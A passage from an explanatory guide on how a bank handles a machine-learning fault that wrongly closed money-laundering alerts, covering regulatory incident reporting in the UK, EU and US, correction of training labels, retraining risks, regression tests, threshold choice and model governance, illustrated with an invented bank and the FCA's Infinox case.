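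A fault that froze thousands of accounts would probably be reportable, because it would cut customers off from their money. The invented bank's fault is a weaker case. It damaged customers' data, since a field was blank, but it stopped no service and caused no known harm to consumers. The bank could argue about whether missed laundering threatens market integrity, but it doesn't need to settle this before it contacts the FCA, because Principle 11 covers the failure anyway. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) similarly advises that near misses don't belong in the new system, but that a firm should consider whether the general duties require a report.

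### DORA's staged reports

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025, requires several reports on each major incident. The first is due within four hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours after it becomes aware of the incident. If the firm classifies the incident as major only after that 24-hour limit, it has four hours from the classification. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, even if nothing has changed. The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report, and should include the root cause and replace estimates with actual figures.

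An incident without malicious access is major if it affects a critical service and meets two of six tests, which cover the clients and transactions affected, reputation, duration, geographical spread, data losses and cost. The invented bank's fault lasted far longer than the 24 hours the duration test requires. The test for data losses includes damage to data that impairs a firm's ability to meet regulatory requirements, and the blank country field impaired the bank's ability to do so. The fault would probably count as major if the authorities treat alert triage as part of a critical service. If this reading of the rules is right, the same fault could require an incident report in the EU but not in the UK.

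DORA also requires a review after a major incident that disrupts a firm's core activities. Reviewers examine the cause, how quickly staff responded, how well they investigated, and whether they escalated the problem and communicated properly. Such a review suits a surveillance failure well because it covers both the fault and the two months in which nobody noticed the closure rate. If the regulator asks, all but the smallest firms must tell it what they changed afterwards.

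### When the AI Act could apply

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A bank is a provider if it builds a system and uses it under its own name. If it buys the system instead, it is a deployer and must inform the provider and the authorities of any serious incident it identifies.

Most financial surveillance falls outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging a person's creditworthiness but expressly excludes detecting financial fraud, and it doesn't mention banks' money-laundering checks. A surveillance system could still be high-risk if a firm also used it for a listed purpose. For example, a bank might use a customer's money-laundering score in its lending decisions, or a firm might use its trade surveillance system to evaluate its traders as employees.

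Even then, the failure has to meet the definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A missed money-laundering case would seldom qualify, but a system that excluded customers because of their ethnic origin might. If other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on the provider, Article 73 requires reports only for the fundamental-rights category.

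A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, so the reporting duty should have little effect on banks before then. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. If a bank's agent runs on such a model, the developer has that duty.

### The invented bank's deadlines

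On 30 April the invented bank has one wrongly closed alert and no explanation for it. It gets its sample result on 12 May and finishes reading the higher-scoring group on 20 June. The final column shows the US deadline for reporting a customer whom the bank finds suspicious on that date.

| Invented case | What the bank knows | What it does | US SAR due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | One wrongly closed alert | Calls its supervisor, assesses the technology incident and investigates the customer | 30 May |
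| 12 May | Nine of 600 sampled alerts needed escalation | Investigates the nine and updates its supervisor | 11 June |
| 20 June | 170 alerts needed escalation in all | Investigates the last cases and reports the count | 20 July |

An alert that needed escalation isn't yet a suspicion, so some investigations will end without a report and others will lead to reports with a later deadline. The cautious choice is to count the deadline from the date the reviewer first read the alert. If the bank held all its reports until 20 June, any report on a customer found suspicious before 21 May would be late. UK and EU law would allow even less delay, because they require reports promptly or as soon as practicable rather than within a fixed number of days.

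Several reporting deadlines start running before anyone knows the cause of the failure. The bank can suspect a customer without knowing why the model closed his alert. A UK bank must contact the FCA as soon as it has information suggesting a significant breach. In the EU, the bank becomes aware of an incident on 30 April, though it may not be able to classify the incident as major until it finds the blank fields. In the US, the 36-hour limit starts only if the bank determines that the fault materially disrupted its operations, which is doubtful here.

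The final report required by DORA could fall due before the review ends. If the bank sent its first notice on 1 May, its intermediate report on 4 May and an update on 12 May, the final report would be due on 12 June. By then the bank should know the cause, but its count of missed cases would still be partly an estimate. It could send another intermediate update if something significant changed, or explain the delay to the regulator before the deadline.

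### The first notice

If the invented bank is in the UK, it should phone the FCA on 30 April and follow up in writing the next morning. By then it can count the closures from its logs but can't yet explain them. This draft covers the three things the FCA asks for in a breach notice: the circumstances, the rule breached and the steps the firm is taking.

| Part | Invented notice, 1 May |
|---|---|
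| Summary | Our software wrongly closed at least one money-laundering alert. It may have closed others. |
| Facts | We raised 20,000 alerts in March and April, and the software closed 12,000 of them without an analyst. In January and February it closed 6,000 of 20,000. We found the error on 30 April because of an outside inquiry. |
| Action so far | We switched off automatic closure on 30 April. We have saved the model, its settings and its logs. Analysts now receive every new alert. |
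| Unknowns | We do not know the cause, when it began, how many closures were wrong, or whether other systems have the same fault. |
| Rules | We may have breached SYSC 6.3.1R, on money-laundering controls, and regulation 28 of the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, on monitoring customers. |
| Customers | We know of no account that we wrongly froze or closed because of this fault. We are still checking. |
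| Present risk | We expect a backlog of alerts to grow by about 3,000 a month unless we add staff. |
| Next update | 12 May, with the result of a random sample of closed alerts. We will write sooner if we find the cause, another affected system or harm to customers. |
| Contact | The chair of the review, with a direct telephone number. |

The notice gives no estimate of missed cases because the bank has no basis for one yet. It also doesn't present the increase of 6,000 closures as the number affected, because the supervisor could easily read that as 6,000 missed cases. On 12 May the bank can report that about 80 to 340 closed alerts needed escalation and explain that this range comes from a sample of 600.

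The notice also leaves out the customer's name, the police request, and whether the bank has filed a SAR on the customer, because many people handle the notice and these details could reveal an investigation. The supervisor can ask for the name and the police request.

### Infinox

Infinox Capital, a London broker, found that it had breached transaction reporting rules but did not disclose the breach. In October 2022 it began offering contracts for difference on individual shares. It had to send the FCA a transaction report on each trade by the end of the next working day, but it sent no reports for about 60 percent of this business.

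One employee decided by hand which products the firm had to report, and nobody checked the decisions. The FCA does not describe any machine learning. The FCA uses transaction reports to search for market abuse, so it could not see the trades the firm left out.

An outside reviewer hired by Infinox found the gap on 16 March 2023. The reviewer recommended that the firm investigate how long the gap had lasted and how many trades it affected, and expected that the firm would have to notify the FCA. Infinox did not notify the FCA. The FCA independently noticed a discrepancy in the data and contacted the firm on 5 May, 50 days after the reviewer found the gap.

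Infinox confirmed the failure on 31 May and initially suspected that about 6,000 reports were missing. On 6 July it sent a formal breach notice and said the number could be as high as 50,000. The final count was 46,053. According to the FCA, the firm took a year to provide a complete and accurate figure. It finished sending the missing reports on 15 December.

Infinox could have told the FCA on 17 March that reports were missing from one account and that it didn't yet know how many. Wanting to count the trades first is a weak defence of the delay, because eleven weeks after the discovery the firm's estimate was still less than a seventh of the true figure.

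It also did not have to decide whether the breach was serious, because the FCA's notification rules require a firm to report any breach of MiFIR, the law that covers transaction reports. Firms apply the test of significance only to other categories, such as breaches of FCA rules.

The FCA fined Infinox £99,200 in January 2025. It started with £2 for each missing report, or £92,106, and took 20 percent of that for the seriousness of the breach. It then added 10 percent for aggravating factors, multiplied the result by seven to deter others, and gave a 30 percent discount for settling:

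£92,106 × 0.20 × 1.10 × 7 × 0.70 ≈ £99,290

which it rounded down. Late disclosure was one of three aggravating factors, along with earlier reporting failures and the guidance that the FCA had already given the industry. Without the 10 percent, and with everything else unchanged, the fine would have been about £90,000. All three factors together therefore cost Infinox roughly £9,000, which is a weak financial reason for a firm to come forward quickly.

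### Early notice or confirmation

Other authorities can reward prompt disclosure much more. Under the guidelines of OFAC, the US sanctions authority, voluntary disclosure halves the base penalty for an egregious violation. The firm generally loses this benefit if a government agency has already found the violation. A bank whose blank country field also affected sanctions screening would have a strong reason to report the problem early.

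Firms have some good arguments for waiting to report. A first report may be wrong, and staff can't work on the repair while they are writing it. When the FCA consulted on its incident rules, some firms objected that an early report would make them guess at causes and repair times. The FCA responded by limiting the first report to what a firm could reasonably be expected to know and making the cause and estimated repair time optional. It also lets firms withdraw a report if the incident turns out not to meet a reporting threshold.

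Delayed reporting can also cause problems that a firm may not see. The supervisor might know that two other banks have the same fault, or might be about to rely on the firm's data. The FCA found that many firms were reporting incidents several days after detecting them, which would make faults shared between firms harder to spot. Once a regulator asks about a problem first, as happened with Infinox, the firm can no longer show that it would have come forward.

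Metro Bank waited six weeks after finding its date error to tell the FCA. A firm can reasonably take a few hours to rule out a simple mistake, such as a broken chart. After that, it should report what it knows and label estimates clearly. UK firms must also promptly correct any information they learn was wrong or incomplete, so a bank that reports early must send updates.

### Sharing AI incidents between firms

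None of these reports automatically warns other banks. Suppose the invented bank had bought its closure model from a supplier that sold the same model to ten other banks. All ten might treat a blank country field as domestic, but they would learn about the error only if the supplier or a regulator told them.

In *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) propose a global database of AI incidents in finance. Regulators would submit the entries, and part of the database would be public. Existing AI incident databases rely on news stories and submissions from the public. The researchers searched several of them in December 2024 and found that various trading incidents reported by the press or regulators were missing. They attribute such gaps to firms reporting confidentially, and to regulators withholding reports to protect trade secrets and avoid panic or predatory trading.

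The design has 15 required fields and uses percentages instead of amounts. It leaves out dates so that readers can't easily match an entry to a firm. An incident qualifies if AI-driven trading moves a price by more than 5 percent or pushes trading volume more than 20 percent above or below its 30-day average.

This design doesn't suit surveillance failures. The invented bank's fault didn't move any prices, so it wouldn't qualify. Removing dates would also hide one of the most useful clues, because banks that develop a fault in the same week may have installed the same update. Regulators could keep the exact date on file and publish only the quarter, after the firms had repaired the fault.

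The evidence for the proposal is thin. Gupta and colleagues tested it on 2,999 synthetic incidents modelled on published ones. This test can show that software finds patterns in similar data, but not that regulators would share real cases or that firms would learn from them. They also point to aviation, where staff can report errors and near misses without fear of discipline except for gross negligence. They say the reporting system contributed to a 95 percent fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over that period, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to reporting.

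Leaving out firms' names may not be enough to keep entries in a central database confidential. In a country with five large banks, an entry about a large bank that replaced its payment system in spring could identify the bank. Customers and investors might then use the entry in court. Criminals could learn which missing field makes a model close alerts, and some banks might still have the fault. Entries would also have to leave out any details that reveal a SAR. The database itself would attract attackers. The intrusion at FinCEN shows that even a financial intelligence unit's systems are vulnerable, although FinCEN hasn't said whether anyone took data.

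A narrower scheme seems more realistic. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* already describes surveillance faults at three unnamed firms in enough detail for other firms to test for them. Under its new incident rules, the FCA plans to share information with the industry where appropriate and to publish broader findings later. Its forms draw on a common reporting format that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published in April 2025. This should make reports from different countries easier to compare.

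For surveillance systems, a useful entry would describe the type of model, the fault, how long it lasted, how the firm found it and a test that would reveal it. The invented bank could report that a model treated missing countries as domestic and that its closure rate doubled for two months. The bank could recommend deleting the country from old foreign payments and checking whether their scores fall. Another bank could run that test without knowing whose customers were involved.

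## Correcting the model and its training data

Correcting the invented bank's fault takes more work than testing for it, because the fault has also put wrong labels into the records the bank uses to train its models. Those records still label all 12,000 alerts the model closed in March and April as harmless, although 170 of them needed escalation.

### What past decisions can teach a model

A supervised model learns from recorded outcomes called labels. The invented bank's labels came from analysts' past decisions on alerts, so the model also learned any mistakes the analysts had made.

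Analysts' decisions are opinions, and the bank seldom finds out whether they were right. The Dutch Banking Association says there is no gold standard for labels. A bank can use internal escalations, suspicious activity reports (SARs) or closed accounts as labels, but a more serious outcome isn't necessarily a more accurate label. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a project involving staff from two Swedish banks, calls SARs noisy labels because they often contain unverified or subjective suspicions. In the insurance data behind *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a claim counted as laundering if the insurer had refused it and filed a report. Public court records show no money laundering prosecutions in any of these cases.

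A web search found no published measurement of how often analysts who review alerts are wrong. The invented bank's two reviewers disagreed on 20 of their 200 test alerts, so at least one of them was wrong on each of those 20.

The bank also has to choose a label that fits the model's job. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* compared three definitions of the target and found that training on laundering cases alone gave the weakest results. Adding related fraud cases helped the model find more laundering within a limited number of investigations. The invented bank uses its model to decide whether an analyst should see an alert, so "needed an analyst" is a better label than "led to a SAR". With the SAR label, an alert that deserved investigation but had an innocent explanation would count as one the model should have closed.

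No person reviews an alert that the system closes automatically. If the bank treats these alerts as harmless cases, it trains the new model to copy the old one, including how the old model handled blank country fields.

Activity that never raised an alert has no label, and the cases that do get one may be unrepresentative. In the simulated payments of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5 percent of criminal payments received a confirmed label, and evasive schemes received one about half as often as standard schemes. A model trained on those labels would learn mostly from criminals who are easier to catch. Labels can also arrive late. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), the software flagged accounts that were not on a list of known fraudsters, and the platform later banned many of them.

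### Correcting the labels

The bank should keep the old records as evidence and build a separate training file with corrected labels.

| Invented case: alerts closed in March and April | Number | Old label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now above 0.20, needed escalation | 170 | Harmless | Needed an analyst |
| Now above 0.20, other alerts | 5,830 | Harmless | Harmless, after human review |
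| Still below 0.20, in the sample | 300 | Harmless | Harmless, after human review |
| Still below 0.20, unread | 5,700 | Harmless | None |

The 5,700 unread alerts are probably almost all harmless, but nobody has confirmed it. The same applies to the 6,000 alerts that the model closed in January and February, except for any that reviewers have since read.

The corrected file contains every alert from the higher-scoring group but only one in twenty from the lower. If the bank trained the model on this file directly, low-scoring alerts would be underrepresented. The bank can correct for this by giving each of the 300 sampled alerts a weight of 20, so that together they represent all 6,000.

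Language models need a similar correction even if nobody retrains them, because an agent that looks up similar past alerts could find the 170 wrong closures and use them as precedents. This is an inference from how such systems work, but correcting the case files takes little work.

### How retraining can repeat the failure

Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that a decision-maker sees only because of earlier decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court that kept a defendant in jail can't learn whether he would have returned for trial. Similarly, a bank doesn't learn what an analyst would have found in an alert that its model closed.

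Suppose 30 of every 1,000 alerts of one kind need escalation. The model closes half of the 1,000, including half of the 30, and analysts find the other 15. If the bank counts every closed alert as harmless, the next model learns a rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent. It gives these alerts lower scores and might close three-quarters of them. Analysts would then find only seven or eight, and the model after that would learn a rate of about 0.75 percent. Each new set of training data makes the crime look rarer, although its actual rate hasn't changed.

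Leaving out the unread closures avoids this error but can cause another. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on observed outcomes can push a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow. Their proof uses a simple example that can be pictured as lending. Every applicant would repay, but the model has a single weight that favours one applicant in ten. Any weight above zero makes it reject the other nine. The lender then sees repayments only from favoured applicants, so retraining raises the weight to its maximum. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, retraining would set the weight to zero.

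The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues keep the rejected applicants in the calculation and assume the worst outcome within a plausible range. In their lending experiment, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) reports a related problem in simulated insurance claims, where two characteristics affected the chance of fraud equally. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 investigations each, always investigating the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Every claim selected this way had both characteristics at their maximum. The results therefore showed the combined effect of the two characteristics but not how much each contributed, and the model settled on wrong values. When the researchers instead chose claims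 at random, favoring those with higher predictions, the model learned the right values. They haven't proved that this always works or tested it on real claims.

Banks learn about some of the fraud they miss because victims complain. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which describes a language-model agent for detecting payment fraud, notes that missed fraud becomes visible later, but a bank never finds out that a payment it wrongly blocked was honest. Laundering usually has no victim who disputes the payment, so a bank may never learn about the laundering it misses either.

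Human closures can be harder to correct for than automatic ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the person deciding may have seen information the model lacks. For example, an analyst might have closed an alert after a phone call she never recorded. The invented bank's model closes alerts based only on their scores, so the bank can correct for those closures by reading a random sample of them.

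Retraining can work well when people have checked the labels. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce risk system that retrains when its main performance measure falls by 5 percent. The paper reports that performance rose for about a week after one such update, which added cases checked by experts. The figures come from the system's developers, but the result is plausible.

Discarding every doubtful label would also leave fewer labels for training, which can weaken detection. Östman and colleagues simulated 100,000 accounts, 1,850 of them involved in laundering, and trained several kinds of model with different shares of the labels. Detection was worse with fewer labels. They tested missing labels rather than wrong ones, so their results can't show how many errors a bank should tolerate to keep a larger training set.

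### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Effect at the invented bank | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the country field | Removes the cause of the 6,000 extra closures | Another field could go blank later |
| Reject incomplete inputs | Sends every alert with an important blank to an analyst | More work whenever data is missing |
| Recalibrate | A lower threshold keeps more alerts open | The scores are still wrong |
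| Retrain | The model learns from corrected labels | It may learn new errors |
| Send uncertain cases to people | Analysts see alerts with scores near the threshold | The model can be wrong without seeming uncertain |
| Withdraw the model | Ends automatic closure | Analysts receive 6,000 more alerts every two months than they can handle |

The invented bank should restore the country field and reject incomplete inputs. With the field restored, the model closes 6,000 of the 20,000 alerts, as it did before March, and a sample of 300 of those closures contained no missed cases. There is little evidence that anything else in the model is wrong, so retraining would risk damaging parts that work. Retraining would also change the scale of the scores, so a threshold of 0.20 might no longer close the same alerts.

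Rejecting incomplete inputs protects the bank the next time a field goes blank, even if nobody notices that a feed has failed. If too many payments arrive incomplete, the analysts' queue will grow, which is much easier to notice than a shrinking queue.

Sending uncertain cases to people suits a different kind of fault. *FAA Framework* (2025) tested the approach on card fraud, but used a language model to investigate the 1,500 alerts for which a detection model's scores were least certain. This raised the detection model's F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are genuine with the share of fraud caught, by 8.7 to 8.8 percent on two data sets. The result doesn't show what human analysts would achieve. Reviewing uncertain cases also wouldn't have protected the invented bank from alerts that scored far below 0.20 because of a blank country, since those would have looked safe to close.

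Retraining makes more sense when customers or criminals have changed their behaviour and the old model no longer fits. The Dutch Banking Association recommends a more thorough redesign if retraining doesn't restore performance. The invented bank would have reason to consider either if it found missed cases with complete data and low scores. It should withdraw the model if it can't explain those cases or make the model pass its tests.

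### Tests built from the incident

A regression test checks that a change to software hasn't brought back an old fault or broken something that worked. The invented bank can build several from its incident and run them before every release of the model or the payment system:

- Run the 170 alerts exactly as the model first received them, including the blanks. It should close none of them.
- Run the same alerts with the country restored. All 170 should score above 0.20.
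- Take foreign payments from before March and remove one important field at a time. Every resulting alert should go to an analyst.
- Run the 300 low-scoring alerts that reviewers found harmless, with complete data. The model should still close nearly all of them.

The last test matters because a model that closed nothing would pass the other three.

If the bank retrains on the 170 alerts, the new model may pass the tests by memorising those alerts. The bank should reserve some customers for testing and keep all their alerts out of the training file. If it split the data by alert instead, the same customer could appear in both files, and the model could pass by recognising that customer's habits.

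These tests catch only faults similar to the one the bank has already had. Overall performance measures can miss new ones, as a simulation in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) shows. After retraining, a synthetic fraud model began to factor in whether customers belonged to a group unrelated to fraud. The total cost of its bad decisions rose by only 3 percent, and the alarm on that total did not go off in any of the 200 remaining batches of 1,000 transactions. The bank should compare the old and new models separately for each product and customer group, even if the totals look fine.

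### Fresh data and parallel running

The bank also needs to test the corrected model on alerts that were not used to build or repair it. Switching off automatic closure on 30 April has made this easier, because analysts now judge alerts that the model would have closed. They can't read them all, so they should choose which to read at random or in order of arrival. If they read the highest-scoring alerts first, the labelled alerts will again be an unrepresentative sample.

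In a parallel run, the corrected model scores each new alert but can't close any, and analysts decide without seeing the score. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheque fraud, suggests keeping a register that marks each model version as shadow, production or retired, and recording the version beside every score.

The Dutch Banking Association doesn't consider a parallel run necessary by default. It also rejects the standard that a new system must find every case the old one found, and asks for a net improvement. This is sensible for a planned replacement backed by good evidence, but a model that has just failed needs more proof. The invented bank's analysts are already reading the alerts, so a parallel run would add little work.

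It would also provide much better evidence than the original sample. Of 10,000 alerts in a month, the model would probably mark about 3,000 for closure. If analysts read 7,000 of the 10,000 in no particular order, they would see about 2,100 of those. If none needed escalation, the upper limit on the share of wrong closures would fall from 1 percent to about

1 − 0.05^(1/2100) ≈ 0.14%

The bank should compare the number of cases found as well as the share of alerts that are genuine. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) reports a five-month comparison, outside finance, of a new model with existing rules. Investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 model alerts they reviewed (13 percent) and 71 of the 1,925 rule alerts (4 percent). The model was a useful addition because the most important rules had missed 19 of its 23 cases. But the rules had produced about three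 times as many confirmed cases, and a firm that looked only at percentages might have switched the rules off. Investigators reviewed very different proportions of the two queues, so the figures don't show which method would find more cases if every alert were reviewed.

In Nahimana and Gaba's experiment, combining several models cut alerts from 72 to 65, but also cut the laundering transactions found from 64 to 59.

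### Where to set the threshold

Once the model works again, the bank has to decide whether 0.20 is still the right threshold. In the invented case, half of the 6,000 alerts that remain below 0.20 score between 0.10 and 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would therefore send 3,000 more alerts to analysts every two months. At 30 minutes each, this would take

3,000 × 0.5 = 1,500 hours

The sample suggests that at most about 60 missed cases remain below 0.20. If all of them score above 0.10 and analysts recognise every one, the cost is

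1,500 / 60 = 25 hours per extra case found

| Invented case, every two months | Extra alerts for analysts | Extra hours | Most extra cases found | Fewest hours per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close below 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Close below 0.10 | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 60 | 25 |
| No automatic closure | 6,000 | 3,000 | About 60 | 50 |

The lower threshold would require about five more full-time analysts, because the present staff can handle only the 14,000 alerts they would receive at 0.20. Working at the same speed, analysts took 3,000 hours to read the 6,000 alerts in the higher group and found 170 cases, or about 18 hours per case. Twenty-five hours per case seems reasonable by comparison, but it is the best possible result. If the extra alerts contained only 15 cases, each would take 100 hours to find, and the bank would spend the same 1,500 hours even if there were none.

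The parallel run can narrow this range. In a month, analysts would read about 1,050 alerts scoring between 0.10 and 0.20. If none needed escalation, 3,000 such alerts would probably contain at most about nine missed cases, and the minimum analyst time per missed case would rise to about 170 hours.

Even a precise figure wouldn't settle the choice, because it gives every case equal weight. One missed case might involve a few hundred pounds and another the proceeds of human trafficking. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, measured how much fraud remained among transactions that a model approved automatically. The fraudulent share by value was about three times the share by number in one set of card payments, but less than a twentieth of it in a set of cryptocurrency transactions. A bank that counted only cases would underestimate the losses in the first set and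 overestimate them in the second.

Most of the missed cases may also involve one type of crime. If nearly all of them concerned terrorist financing, the bank could send analysts the lower-scoring alerts for that crime only and keep the threshold at 0.20 for the rest. Analysts could instead spend the 1,500 hours working through the backlog or looking for schemes that currently raise no alerts, which might uncover more serious crime. The calculation estimates the extra work a lower threshold would require, but the bank still has to decide how many missed cases, and of what kind, it will accept.

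### Checking closures after release

Whatever threshold it chooses, the bank should keep reading a random sample of closed alerts. This would provide labels for closures that analysts otherwise wouldn't see, and show whether the model was getting worse. Deng proposes allowing automatic decisions only while recent random checks support them. If a check finds no errors, the number of cases it must contain is

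n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − (α − ρ))

rounded up. Here α is the highest acceptable error rate, δ is the accepted chance of wrongly approving automation, and ρ is an allowance for how much the error rate may have risen since the checked cases. With α at 1 percent, δ at 5 percent and no allowance for change, the bank needs 299 alerts. If the error rate may have risen by half a percentage point, it needs 598. If it may have risen by a full point, no number of old alerts is enough. Deng's complete method requires more cases when a bank tests several thresholds or repeats the test.

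Random checks also take up the time that automation is supposed to save. Deng simulated them on public data about online payments. When staff checked 5 percent of payments, there was too little evidence to automate many decisions, and people had to review 27 percent of all payments. Checking 10 percent reduced this to 23 percent, but checking 30 percent raised it to 38 percent. The best rate differed between data sets, so the invented bank can't simply copy it. Checking 300 of its 6,000 closures every two months would take 150 hours, a tenth of the staff time that lowering the threshold would require.

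## The review report and changes to model governance

The team at the invented bank knows what went wrong and how to repair the model. It now has to write this down for people outside the team, including the board members who will fund the changes and whoever investigates the next failure.

### What the report should contain

A reader should be able to check the report's conclusions without asking its writers. The contents below are a proposal, not a legal form.

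The timeline gives the dates when the fault began, when someone could first have noticed it, when someone did, and when the damage stopped. Separate dates help readers distinguish the fault from the delay in finding it. At the invented bank, that delay was mostly due to poor monitoring.

The scope section lists the systems, dates and customers that the team examined, and what the team left out. The evidence section describes each test and gives the location of the records, so that another validator can repeat the test.

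Each cause needs a confidence level with a fixed meaning, because a cautious validator may write "probably" where a manager would write "certainly" to mean the same thing. The team could use "high" when a test or a record from the time confirms the cause, "moderate" when witnesses agree but no test or record confirms it, and "low" when the cause fits the facts but other explanations do too.

The report should separate missed cases that people found from estimates of how many remain. For each important decision, it should record who made it, when, and what they knew. Anyone who disagreed should describe the disagreement in their own words, because the chair may soften it without meaning to.

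Customers' names and anything that would reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR) belong in a separate file with restricted access.

| Part | Invented report, 30 June |
|---|---|
| Summary | For two months our software wrongly closed money-laundering alerts because payments arrived without the counterparty's country. |
| Timeline | 1 March: the fault begins. 30 April: an analyst finds it after an outside inquiry, and we stop automatic closure. 12 May: first sample result. 20 June: we finish reading the higher-scoring closures. |
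| Scope | All 12,000 automatic closures in March and April. Sanctions screening has a separate review. |
| Evidence | Original payment records, the saved model, replays of 20,000 alerts, a reading of 6,300 closed alerts, and interviews. |
| Causes | High confidence: the new payment system left the country blank, the model treated blanks as domestic, and nobody had to retest the model after a change elsewhere. Moderate confidence: staff saw a shorter queue and did not ask why. |
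| Missed cases and harm | 170 closed alerts needed escalation. Up to about 60 more may remain among the 5,700 we have not read. We know of no account that we wrongly restricted. |
| Decisions | 30 April: the model owner stopped automatic closure. 12 May: the chair ordered a full reading of the higher-scoring group. 20 June: the chair left the other 5,700 closures unread so that analysts could return to new alerts. |
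| Dissent | The validator wanted to read 300 more low-scoring closures. If they had contained no missed cases, the upper limit would have fallen from about 60 to 30. |
| Corrective actions | Send alerts with missing data to analysts, set an alarm on the closure rate, control changes to the payment system, and clear the backlog. |
| Remaining uncertainty | We do not know whether the model closed suspicious alerts before March. A sample from January and February is due on 17 July. |
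| Present risk | About 12,300 new alerts are waiting for an analyst. |

The last figure is a cost of the review itself. The bank received 20,000 alerts in May and June. Its analysts could read 14,000 in that time, but they spent part of it on 6,300 old ones:

20,000 − (14,000 − 6,300) = 12,300

If the staff take alerts in order, one raised on 30 June will wait almost two months. Restarting the model won't shorten the queue, because it will pass on about 7,000 alerts a month, which is about as many as the staff can read. Clearing the backlog of 12,300 alerts at half an hour each would take 6,150 hours, which the present staff don't have.

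### Weak and strong actions

Retraining staff would have prevented none of the wrong closures at the invented bank, because no analyst saw those alerts. It is still a tempting recommendation because it costs little and nobody objects to it. A stronger action changes the system that failed, and someone can test whether the change worked.

| Weak action | Stronger action in the invented case | Owner and deadline | Test of effect |
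|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain staff | Send every alert with an important blank field to an analyst | Model owner, 15 July | The validator blanks one field at a time in 200 old alerts, and all of them reach an analyst |
| Watch the model more closely | Set an alarm for a daily closure rate below 22.5% or above 37.5% | Head of alert operations, 10 July | A replay of March's closures sets off the alarm |
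| Improve communication between teams | Block payment-system releases until the model owner approves the test results | Head of payment technology, 31 July | A trial release with a blank country field can't go live |
| Deal with the backlog | Hire temporary analysts | Chief operating officer, 31 July | By 31 October, no alert waits more than ten days |

In a real report, each owner would be a named person, because a position can be vacant. The deadlines have to fit the risk. The bank can't restart automatic closure until the first two actions have passed their tests, however long that takes.

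Training is the right response when people lacked knowledge or skill. It might have helped the staff at Dinosaur Merchant Bank who misread the date of a news item. An attendance list would show that the training took place, but not that it worked. The firm could slip test files with confusing dates into the analysts' normal work. If the true error rate were 5 percent, the chance of seeing no errors in 59 independent files would be

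0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

so 59 correct answers would be fairly good evidence that the rate had fallen below that level.

### From findings to governance

Restoring the country field fixes one model. The bank also has to change how it controls all its models, or another team will make the same mistake with another field.

| Part of governance | Finding at the invented bank | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | The entry for the model did not list the payment system as a source of data | List the source and owner of every important input |
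| Risk rating | The rating ignored the fact that no person saw the closures | Raise the rating of any model that can end an inquiry on its own |
| Revalidation | Nobody tested the model after 1 March | Retest after a change to an input, as well as on a schedule |
| Change approval | The payment team could release software without the model owner's agreement | Require that agreement for any change to a listed input |
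| Monitoring limits | The closure rate doubled without a warning | Let the alarm open an incident without the model owner's permission |
| Vendor contract | A supplier could change a field without telling the bank | Require notice and test data before the change |
| Board indicators | The board did not see the closure rate | Show it beside the previous twelve months |
| Audit plan | No auditor had examined automatic closures | Check a sample of closures and recent releases within a year |

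The inventory matters most because the other changes depend on it. The payment team can't ask for the model owner's agreement if it doesn't know the model uses its data. In November 2026 the OCC published a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses its title phrase to mean AI. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC envisions an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, monitoring and backup arrangements.

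The law firm Mayer Brown advises banks to keep the permitted use described in the inventory consistent with the one in the supplier's contract. Polsinelli, another law firm, recommends contract terms on notice of important changes and incidents, audit rights and cooperation with investigations, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*. The firm points out that an existing supplier may switch models or add an agent under a contract written before either change. A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier, but it can still test the product after each update it learns about.

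The board needs only a few indicators, but it also needs earlier figures to compare them with, which Dinosaur's board didn't have. The invented bank's board could track the closure rate, the missed cases found in random checks, the age of the oldest unread alert and the number of overdue actions. The age of the oldest unread alert helps the board spot a false recovery, in which the model looks healthy but thousands of alerts are still unread.

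### Who may close an action

The owner of an action can report that the work is complete but shouldn't decide whether it succeeded. A validator who didn't build the repair runs the test. The chair of the review then closes the action, or the second line does if the team has disbanded. If the test fails and managers want to accept the remaining risk, the board committee should decide whether to accept it and record its reasons.

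Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes a similar idea for repairs to customers' accounts in the OCC's framework. After an AI error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that the repairs are complete. A bank that has sent 1,000 payments would therefore need someone else to check whether it should have sent 1,200.

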